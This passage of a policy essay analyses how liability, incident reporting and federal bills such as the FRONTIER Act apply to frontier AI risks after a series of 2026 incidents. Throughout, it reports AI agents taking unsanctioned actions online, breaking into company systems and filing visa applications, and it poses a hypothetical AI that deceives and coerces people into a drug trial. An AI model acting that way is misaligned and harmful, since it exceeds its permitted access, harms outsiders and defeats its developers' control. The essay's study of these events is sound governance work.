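As incidents accumulate, developers will find it harder to claim surprise. From July 25 to 28, days after OpenAI's announcement, the UK government's AI Security Institute ran hacking tests in which it deliberately allowed internet access. Willison quotes its finding that AI agents took unsanctioned action online in 19 instances, some aimed at real people and organizations. The attacks failed, and the institute knew of no resulting harm. But a developer who knows that a test might go wrong is still closer to being reckless or negligent than to intending to break into a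 particular computer. A victim could sue for negligence without proving intent, though American courts often restrict such claims when the loss is purely financial.

### The official response

The European Commission convened its scientific panel of AI experts on October 9 to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the panel that the first formal requests for information had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Constantin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, but that the Commission's AI Office had found them insufficient.

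Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the models had hit any organizations based in the EU, according to Stanciuc. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. All the break-ins with known dates by the four companies' models happened before August 2, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers, so the companies may also dispute whether it can punish them for earlier conduct.

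California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November. He does not appear to have announced a case against Anthropic, Meta or Google, but it is unclear whether he is investigating them. In February, during an earlier dispute, his office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny investigations.

OpenAI, which had previously opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend the law to models in training and testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its proposal would cover conduct that could get past another company's security and expose confidential information, even before an injury occurred. Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

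No federal agency appears to have announced enforcement action over the break-ins by early December, though at least one dealt with stray AI agents itself. In October, sources told the New York Times that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. The department processed none of them. OpenAI has asked Congress for national safety requirements, including clear rules on reporting incidents.

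### Did voluntary disclosure work?

Anthropic's conduct is the best evidence that it did. The company contacted the first victims three days after finding the cases and told the public three days later, well within the 15 days SB 53 would have allowed. It gave METR access to employees and to records beyond the period of the incidents, and publicly corrected its own diagnosis.

OpenAI's decision to publish also prompted Anthropic to search for similar cases. A report under SB 53 could not have done this, because California may not pass a confidential report to other developers. Bonta was also able to sue OpenAI, even though SB 53 had not required the company to report the break-in at Hugging Face.

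Google's silence is the best evidence on the other side. Gemini and Anthropic's research model both stopped when they recognized a real target, but Anthropic published its case within a week of finding it, while Google waited at least seven weeks and then responded to a newspaper. Google's reason was that nobody had suffered harm. SB 53 uses a similar test, so the silence was probably lawful in California. OpenAI also did not disclose its agents' attack on a software registry in May; outside researchers revealed it in September.

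The delays also hid a common cause of incidents at Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI. Irregular had run the tests behind them, but this became public piece by piece between July 30 and September 18. An authority that had received prompt reports from all four companies could have seen the connection sooner and warned Irregular's other customers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy and lists better reporting of serious incidents among the things California still needs. In this episode, nearly all the public evidence came from companies' own posts, journalists and outside researchers.

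Mandatory reporting might not have made companies more open in every case. The two companies reportedly under formal European investigation published the most about their break-ins. OpenAI's case was also the most serious, and the Commission sent questions to other developers, so the investigations do not show that the Commission is punishing openness. But a company that finds a similar case next year may hesitate to publish details the law does not require.

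The gaps come only partly from breach law. Breach law applies when data is exposed, and that trigger would have fit Anthropic's case with the shared name better than SB 53's does. A follow-up report, like the one Europe's NIS2 directive requires, would have suited a company that changed its explanation between July and September. But SB 53, like the 2002 breach law, does not require companies to look for incidents, and Anthropic's January case went undetected for about seven months even though the evidence was in the company's own records.

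## Whether the inherited enforcement models fit frontier risks

As far as anyone knows, the 2026 break-ins did limited damage, and the companies responsible could easily have paid for it. Frontier laws also have to deal with disasters that no company could pay for. An economic test from the 1980s helps show which enforcement models would still work against such disasters.

### Shavell's test

A government can control a dangerous activity by making companies pay for the harm they cause (liability) or by requiring precautions in advance (safety regulation). The legal economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a paper that appeared in a law journal the next year, lists four conditions that determine which works better:

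- Knowledge: liability suits risks that companies understand better than officials do, because it lets companies choose the precautions.
- Ability to pay: liability loses force if the harm could exceed what the company owns.
- Chance of a lawsuit: liability also loses force if victims can't trace the harm to its source, or if each victim loses too little to sue.
- Administrative cost: courts have work to do only after an accident, while inspectors cost money every year.

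How well these enforcement models fit frontier risks also depends on whether anyone can undo the harm and whether small failures give warning of large ones. A website can take an image offline, but nobody can recall a released pathogen or published model weights. Aviation became safer partly because investigators could learn from minor faults. An AI model that behaved well until it had an opportunity to do serious damage might produce no such faults.

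In a companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the argument into mathematics. A company that must pay for any harm it causes chooses its spending on precautions, x, to minimize

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h is the harm. q is the chance that victims sue, and y is the value of the company's assets. Society would want the company to minimize x + p(x) × h instead. The two goals match only if victims are certain to sue and the company can pay in full.

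### A $100 billion disaster

Suppose a developer's models have a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If the developer could pay only $20 billion before going bankrupt, its expected liability is $20 million a year, even if victims are certain to sue and win. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone could trace the disaster to the developer, its expected liability falls to $10 million. The developer also has no more financial reason to guard against a $100 billion disaster than a $20 billion one, since it would lose everything either way.

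Suppose a better security system would halve the risk for $15 million a year. It would be a bargain for society, because it would cut the expected harm by $50 million. But under strict liability, which applies even to careful companies, it would reduce the developer's expected payments by only $10 million, so a developer that cared only about money would not buy it.

Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court would consider the security system part of reasonable care, the developer could spend $15 million on it and avoid the whole $20 million of expected liability. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) shows that negligence can preserve this incentive unless the company's assets fall too far short of the harm. If the system cost $30 million, it would still be worth buying for society, but the developer would have no financial incentive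 to buy it under either rule.

California's SB 53 allows a fine of at most $1 million per violation, which would barely change the developer's incentive to go without the $15 million system. Even if the developer had promised the system in its safety framework and was certain to be fined for leaving it out, going without it would cost $11 million a year under strict liability instead of $10 million, which is still less than $15 million.

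The example leaves out reputation, conscience and the fear of prison. Some developers also belong to companies that could pay far more than $20 billion, so the harm would have to be larger to exceed what they could pay. But every company has a limit, beyond which greater harm adds no financial incentive to prevent it, and frontier laws are meant to address the worst cases.

In Shavell's model, the regulator can't see how much risk each company creates, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Combining a modest standard with liability is therefore often best, because liability pushes the riskier companies to do more than the standard requires. When companies can pay for only a small part of the harm, however, liability adds nothing, and the standard has to be as strict as it would be without lawsuits. On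 this reasoning, liability could provide much of the incentive to prevent a cyberattack that costs $500 million, but very little of the incentive to prevent an engineered pandemic.

### Rating the inherited tools

The table rates six inherited tools against severe frontier risks only. Takedown would do much better if the harm were an intimate image.

| Tool | Uses the best knowledge of the risk | Works if the firm can't pay or escapes suit | Cheap to run | Acts before irreversible harm | Picks up small failures |
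|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown | Poor. Complainants see one output and not the model's abilities. | Poor. Somebody must first find the harm and its source. | Good. Work begins only after a complaint. | Poor. Removal can't recall a pathogen. | Partial. Complaints reveal common misuse but not rare failures. |
| Consent | Poor. The user knows far less than the developer. | Poor. A signed form adds nothing to the firm's assets. | Partial. Forms are cheap, but checking ages is not. | Poor. Most potential victims are not users. | Poor. Consent forms record no failures. |
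| Notification | Partial. The developer must share what it knows but need not look. | Partial. Reports help victims trace harm but don't help the firm pay. | Good. There are few frontier developers. | Poor. Most AI reports are due only after harm. | Partial. Near misses often fall outside the rules. |
| Published frameworks | Partial. The best-informed party writes the rules, in its own interest. | Partial. The state can punish a breach without proving harm, but fines are small. | Good. Leading developers already had frameworks. | Partial. Precautions come early, but the developer chooses them. | Partial. A framework can promise tests that reveal them. |
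| Product conformity | Partial. Tests suit products with one purpose better than general models. | Good. Authorities can order a product off the market before anyone sues. | Poor. Standards take years to write. | Partial. Checks come before sale but may miss internal use. | Partial. Makers must monitor products, but only after sale. |
| Registration | Partial. Officials learn about the data but little about abilities. | Partial. Officials can suspend updates without a lawsuit. | Good. Adding a category takes little extra work. | Partial. Filing can become a permit, but only for public services. | Poor. A filing describes a service and not its failures. |

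Takedown and consent fit frontier risks worst because they depend on complainants or users, who know little about a model's dangers. Reports and frameworks draw on the developer's knowledge, but the developer decides how hard to look for dangers or how much to promise. Product conformity is the best model for acting without a lawsuit. Its main weakness is that standards are slow and expensive to write, but this matters less for a handful of frontier developers than for thousands of makers of hiring software, because officials could examine each frontier developer individually.

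### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier rules should apply to the company as a whole. Their example would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. They count five to ten companies at the frontier in the United States.

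Most frontier laws instead start from the computing power used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this an increasingly poor measure of danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding because OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering. It almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047, California's vetoed bill. Developers can also combine many small models, each below the threshold, into one system.

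A law that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would avoid that problem, but it would give developers a reason not to test for those abilities. A threshold based on annual spending would not discourage testing, and legislators could measure spending without settling technical disputes about what counts as training.

Some risks also have little to do with any one model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. A developer might use a model internally to trade on financial markets, where the danger depends partly on the other systems and people involved. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers with banks, which regulators supervise continuously because a bank's products can become risky overnight if its processes fail. Drug regulators, by contrast, can approve products one at a time because a pill doesn't normally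 change after it leaves the factory.

A covered developer might, for example, have to disclose new dangerous abilities at regular intervals, whether or not it was releasing a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe possible duties ranging from transparency through independent safety auditors to constant inspection and licenses like those for nuclear plants, but do not choose between them. They therefore specify whom to regulate but not whether anyone could stop a dangerous project.

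Supporters of regulating companies based on their spending expect some companies to try to avoid the threshold by dividing their spending among subsidiaries, which courts and banking regulators already know how to prevent. These supporters have no good answer if dangerous abilities spread to hundreds of smaller developers. SB 53 is already a compromise between regulating models and regulating companies, since it identifies developers by the computing power used to train their models but then regulates company-wide matters such as internal use and whistleblowing.

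*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers volunteer for certification by private bodies that the government authorizes and oversees. In return, they would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Like section 512 of copyright law, this safe harbor would attract only companies that fear lawsuits.

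### Making developers pay for the risk

The law professor Gabriel Weil would rely mainly on liability. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that developers take too much risk because other people bear most of it, and that liability addresses this cause by making developers bear the risk themselves. Regulators can require established precautions, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. A company that expects to pay for failures has a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of.

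In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues for strict liability, comparing frontier development with blasting and keeping a tiger, for which American law already imposes it. Strict liability also discourages companies from doing too much of a dangerous activity, even if they do it carefully. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care with each model pays no damages, however many risky models it deploys.

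Shavell's survey suggests charging companies for the risk they create instead of the harm they cause, since some couldn't pay for the harm. A firm with $100,000 can't pay for $1 million in damage, but it can pay $10,000 for a 1% chance of causing it. The developer in the earlier example could likewise afford $100 million a year. Weil doubts such a tax would work for AI, because it is so hard to tell in advance how much a particular decision adds to the risk.

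Weil would instead use punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. After a small failure that could have been much worse, the developer would pay for the catastrophe it risked while it still had the money. In one hypothetical case, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer harm worth $100,000 each, so compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each of the 100 would therefore receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

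The punitive damages in this case are 200 times the compensation, and courts have been reluctant to allow such multiples. Courts also normally require malice or recklessness, although Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could change that requirement. Estimating the risk is a bigger difficulty. The punitive damages would have been $200 million if the jury had put the risk at 0.02%, and $20 billion if it had put the risk at 2%. Weil answers that regulators have to make similar guesses, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. But a regulator can revise a rule as evidence accumulates, while a jury's guess would decide the size of a single award.

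The scheme also depends on small failures that lead to lawsuits. The break-ins of 2026 show that such failures occur, but a few hundred exposed or deleted records would be a weak basis for a $2 billion award. Weil concedes that developers might learn to prevent the small failures without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. Punitive damages would therefore be available only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the large risk.

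Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance that increases with their models' dangerous abilities. To deploy a model, a developer would need either an affordable policy or enough capital set aside, so insurers would act somewhat like licensing authorities. This would help only if insurers could judge a developer's precautions. Shavell warns that compulsory insurance otherwise weakens the incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for accidents and can't charge careless customers more. The requirement would also have to count internal use as deployment, or it would miss research models like the one that broke into a company's systems in 2026.

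Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off, even if it made AI safer, because it could greatly increase what they pay to insure against injury. This objection seems weaker for catastrophes than for everyday accidents, since few people could insure themselves properly against a catastrophe anyway.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, Ball's co-author, is Weil's most thorough critic. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, he objects that strict liability ignores benefits to outsiders. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, but its developer would pay for the attacks without being rewarded for those the model prevented. A court deciding whether the developer was negligent could weigh both the harms and the benefits. Weil would handle the benefits separately,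 through subsidies.

Ramakrishnan also sees two dangers in any form of liability. A developer that investigates its models' risks creates evidence for future plaintiffs, so it may prefer not to know, although society relies on developers to discover those risks. And a developer that has already caused more harm than it can pay for may "gamble for resurrection" by taking greater risks, since only a huge success could save it. Ramakrishnan therefore wants the government or independent experts to make sure developers investigate and reduce the risks before harm occurs.

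The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable if an AI model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. A developer could not argue in its defense that its model had acted on its own. If it published a model's weights, it would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by any version of the model.

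In Shavell's terms, the bill would mainly raise q, the chance that victims can sue successfully, and would do much less about y, the developer's assets. Victims could collect the full amount from any developer that had contributed to the model, which would help if one of those developers was rich, but the summary lists no insurance requirement. The $20 billion company in the earlier example would still face only $20 million a year in expected liability. Because the bill applies only after a catastrophe, it would not cover the near misses that Weil's scheme depends on.

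### Is existing law enough?

A legislature could also leave frontier AI to the laws it already has. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that many harmful uses of AI, such as identity fraud, are already crimes. Negligence law applies to new technology automatically. According to Ramakrishnan, negligence law can cover a model that escapes from an internal test, but product liability can't.

Safety standards may matter in court even if they are voluntary. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that American judges ask whether a company's conduct was reasonable, not merely whether it was common. A developer that ignored a respected standard could therefore be negligent even if its competitors ignored it too. Plaintiffs need to know what the developer did, so this supports the paper's call for better records more than it supports leaving the law alone.

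*Generative AI as Digital Media* (Abiri, 2025) defends inherited rules on different grounds. Abiri sees chatbots as the next step after search engines and social media, with the same problems of concentrated power and unreliable information. Abiri therefore argues that the EU's Digital Services Act would suit them better than the AI Act, which focuses on measurable risks. The argument is persuasive for chatbots as sources of news, but Abiri accepts that risk regulation is good at preventing crises in national security and public health, and most frontier risks fall into those two areas.

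Existing law is weakest where there is no physical damage. If a model repeatedly enters a company's database without destroying anything, the company may spend heavily on investigating the intrusions and protecting itself, yet Ramakrishnan finds that tort law offers it no compensation. Ramakrishnan would have courts borrow from computer-crime law to fill this gap. Courts would also let a jury find a developer negligent, without further proof of what the developer did wrong, when its model did something that would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. Courts could take years to develop such rules, and they can do so only when someone brings a suitable case.

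A court can also issue an injunction, an order to stop a dangerous activity before it causes harm. But somebody outside the company would first have to learn about the danger and prove it.

### What the inherited tools supply

Suppose tests in March show that a new model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. Its developer decides to use the model internally until September, to speed up its own research, and then release it.

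In California, the older enforcement tools would produce useful information. A large developer must address internal use of its models in its framework and in its regular summaries for the state, and an employee who works on severe risks could report a violation. The records would later help investigators and injured people establish what the company knew and when.

But no California official could order the developer to stop using the model in April or to keep it off the market in September, and the developer's own framework might permit everything it planned. The European and Chinese rules might not apply while the developer used the model only internally.

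None of the inherited tools gives an authority clear power to hold back a model because its abilities are dangerous, or to control how a developer uses it internally. Entity-based regulation would cover internal use, but legislators would still have to grant the power to intervene, as some bills now propose. An authority with that power would still need the older reporting channels and records to learn about projects it might have to pause.

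## How hard these choices are to undo

Several proposals in Congress would let a federal official hold back a dangerous AI model. Some would also stop states from writing their own rules for frontier AI. The older cases give some idea of how easily legislators could correct either decision later.

### Who revised the old rules

The cases differed most in who had to act to change the law. Colorado replaced its AI Act two years after passing it, and Illinois cut the damages under its biometric law about eighteen months after the White Castle ruling. Congress has not changed the core of section 512 or COPPA's age limit since 1998. The FTC could rewrite much of the COPPA rule, but not what Congress had put in the statute.

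Companies' spending on compliance protected old rules less than Pierson's theory suggests. Platforms had relied for years on birthdays that users typed in, but they removed or restricted millions of Australian accounts within weeks of the new age limit. Compliance spending may matter more when a law is new, because companies that have not yet built anything to comply with a law have little reason to defend it. That probably made Colorado's act easier to repeal. New York's and Illinois's frontier laws, which are not yet in force, are still at that stage.

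People who benefit from a rule can also keep it in place, even if they complain about it. Copyright owners disliked sending repeated notices, and small websites disliked the threat of damages. But if Congress had reopened section 512, the owners could have lost fast removal and the websites could have lost their safe harbor, so both had reason to be careful about asking for a new law.

American courts could change the rules quickly, but they mostly blocked laws that departed from the old templates. Federal judges blocked California's children's design code, Minnesota's nudification ban and, briefly, Colorado's AI Act. *Cox v. Sony* is the main example of a ruling that weakened an old template. These are only a few cases, and some of the orders are temporary.

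Scandals tended to add rules without removing any. The payroll break-in, the ChoicePoint fraud and the outcry over Grok all led to new duties. In response to the break-in at Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add rules on containing models to a bill already before the House (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

### The career of a number

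On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden ordered developers to tell the federal government about any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations". No publicly known model had used that much, so the order was aimed at future models. Biden also directed the Commerce Department to define and update the technical conditions for reporting.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but legislators kept using the number. California had already used it in SB 1047 and used it again in SB 53, and New York and Illinois followed. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bipartisan U.S. House bill from July 2026, repeats the order's phrase word for word, so its drafters clearly copied it, either directly or through a state law.

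The threshold is a weaker guide to danger than it was in 2023. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, matching the performance of a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, less than half the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵.

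Developers can also let a model reason for longer before it answers, as OpenAI did with o1-mini, or train a small model on a large one's answers. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) toward a model's total. But neither counts the computing power a model uses to answer questions, and it is unclear whether a small model's total includes the computing power used to train the large model it learned from.

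A fixed compute threshold can also cover too much. As chips get cheaper, more companies will pass 10²⁶ operations with models that are unremarkable by then. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* also reports a concern that SB 53's thresholds create a "regulatory cliff", because a company just below a threshold avoids duties that apply to one just above it.

Regulators' power to correct the number varies a good deal:

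| Law or bill | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, up or down, unless the Parliament or the Council objects; it can also designate models below the line |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency, from 2027 |
| SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology |
| FRONTIER Act | A Commerce Department official, but only upward |

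Under the FRONTIER Act, the official must review the threshold at least every two years and aim to cover the models that present catastrophic risk, taking more efficient training into account. This is odd, because more efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, and only Congress could do that.

The Institute for Law & AI argued in comments on California's expert report that any threshold will become obsolete, so easy updating should be "a core design consideration". It still preferred computing power, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer alone. The survival of the computing-power threshold is therefore not good evidence of lock-in, because even people who expect it to become obsolete consider it the best starting point available. California's decision to drop SB 1047's power to update the threshold is harder to defend, since legislators had already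 written a better option.

### Four ways to keep a decision open

A sunset clause ends a law, or part of one, on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters therefore have to win a vote to keep the law, instead of opponents having to win one to repeal it.

Sunset clauses have a poor record of limiting preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In 1996 Congress overrode certain state rules on credit reporting until 2004, then made the override permanent in December 2003. In 1998 it barred new state taxes on internet access for three years, then renewed the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. Two examples don't establish a rule, but they show that businesses can use temporary preemption to argue for making it permanent.

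Delegated updating lets an agency change part of a law without a new statute. It works only for the parts the legislature delegates, and only if the agency has the staff and the will to use it. Mandatory review is weaker still, because it requires officials to examine a rule but not to change it. The Copyright Office's long study of section 512 found serious faults in 2020, and Congress left the section unchanged.

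The choice between a federal floor and a federal ceiling may matter more than any of these. A floor overrides only weaker state laws, while a ceiling overrides stricter ones too. The video privacy act of 1988 set a floor, so Michigan could protect book records as well. In 2003 Congress set a ceiling for spam email, which overrode a California law that required recipients' consent and was due to take effect about two weeks later.

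A federal ceiling, which bars states from adding stricter rules, can block useful protections. If Congress had imposed one on breach notification in 2005, modeled on California's original law, states could not have added fixed deadlines or required notice to regulators. Kesari later found that identity theft reports fell more with those provisions than with the basic duty to notify.

The argument for a federal ceiling, which would bar states from setting stricter rules, is that a company can't easily train one model to fifty different standards. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a Cato Institute commentary on Senator Maria Cantwell's frontier framework, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law would help only if it were a single statute that preempted state laws, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. So far, the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are similar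 enough that one framework could largely satisfy all three. The argument for a ceiling would be stronger if states began setting conflicting technical standards.

### The federal proposals of 2026

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It borrowed much of its frontier section from the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. For three years, it would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the developers' federal duties would also have expired after three years. If Congress then did nothing, states could have resumed regulating model development.

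A frontier developer proposed something similar that week under the name "reverse federalism". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Congress would write the states' frontier laws into federal law and then preempt the states. The states could then no longer improve their own template.

Sacha Haworth of the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project complained that the Obernolte-Trahan draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. LawAI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

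In July the two representatives introduced the much shorter FRONTIER Act, which followed half of that advice. A new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year, so companies would no longer choose their standards entirely alone. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a licensed outside organization to judge whether their precautions were adequate.

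The bill would fix some faults in SB 53's reporting rules. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody got hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that the reporting deadline fell from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours. Many of the 2026 break-ins might have qualified as incidents, though the bill does not define "loss of control".

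It would also fill the largest gap in the inherited tools. If tests showed that a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, the commerce secretary could suspend even its internal use by finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could challenge a final order in court and could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

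These time limits make a mistaken order easy to reverse, but other choices in the bill are much harder to undo. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so if the procedure proved too slow or the test too narrow, Congress would have to amend the law.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* defends the bill's reliance on licensed verifiers, who can change their tests as the technology changes. The official must also revoke a verifier's license if its methods become obsolete. This is an advantage over writing tests into a statute, but the bill's flexibility does not extend to the division of power between Washington and the states.

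The bill would permanently bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risks. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bar covers duties already in force, such as SB 53's, and a court might have to decide. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate how people use AI, so the bill would limit them less than some critics of the June draft had feared.

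The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* presents the federal ceiling as a way to prevent a patchwork of state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that the ceiling has no expiration date and that developers would still be the first to decide whether a risky model's benefits justify its release. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and allied groups asked for government-set standards and a federal floor that states could exceed.

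In November, Trahan moved toward the critics by proposing revisions that would require reports of near misses, let the government order companies to correct problems, and preserve stronger state laws. The last change meant abandoning the bill's ceiling on state laws within four months of introducing it. Removing the ceiling would be far harder once companies had adapted to it as law.

Two other proposals make different choices. One is the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on November 19. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling", with outside checks, civil penalties and emergency powers. Maloy, a Utah Republican, welcomed the room it leaves for states, so support for a floor isn't confined to Democrats.

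In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would also let the government block unsafe releases, subject to challenge in federal court. A general duty of care can adapt as knowledge improves, because a court can ask what a careful developer would do now. But the bill would also override state AI laws. Its text was not public by mid-September.

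| Proposal | State frontier laws | Power over a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | Overridden for three years | Voluntary federal testing |
| FRONTIER Act, July | New duties barred permanently | Temporary suspension, including of internal use |
| Senate draft, September | Overridden | Power to block release |
| Trahan's revisions, November | Stronger laws kept | Adds corrective orders |
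| SAFE AI Act outline, November | Stronger laws kept | Emergency power to stop a model |

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). None of the proposals appears to have passed either chamber by early December, so the FRONTIER Act will probably lapse with this Congress, like the KIDS Act.

### Act now or wait

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that still divides people who write about AI law. Governments can easily change how a technology develops while it is new, but they don't yet know what to change, and by the time they do, change has become expensive.

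California's expert report of June 2025 cited the early internet as a warning that first choices about a technology can shape it for decades, and therefore recommended gathering evidence early. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* acknowledges that a hasty law could entrench bad policy and a late one could leave people exposed. It predicts that California's first decisions on whom to cover, how detailed frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports will influence the state's approach for years. The lasting influence of early choices is a good argument for early disclosure rules, although the history of online privacy shows that legislators may not act on the evidence.

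Supporters of "radical optionality" want governments to build up information, expertise and legal powers now so that they can respond quickly later, without committing to detailed rules for a technology they don't yet understand. The FRONTIER Act's expiring orders fit this approach well, but its permanent ceiling on state law does not. The main danger is that officials could misuse a broad reserve power, so any such power needs court review and short time limits.

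*Law Proofing the Future* argues that more should be left to the courts, because statutes written in alarm over a new technology tend to protect established companies and become outdated, while judges can extend general principles one case at a time. The *Netcom* ruling supports this, since it gave complaints a sensible role before Congress wrote section 512. But that dispute was about copied texts, where a mistake would only have cost money, not a risk like an engineered pandemic.

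Others favor narrow fixes that expire, so that legislators can deal with a known problem without settling the whole subject. An expiry date works well for a rule that may soon be unnecessary. It is riskier for an emergency power, which could lapse through congressional inaction just as models became more dangerous. A sunset on preemption would instead return the power to legislate to the states if Congress failed to act.
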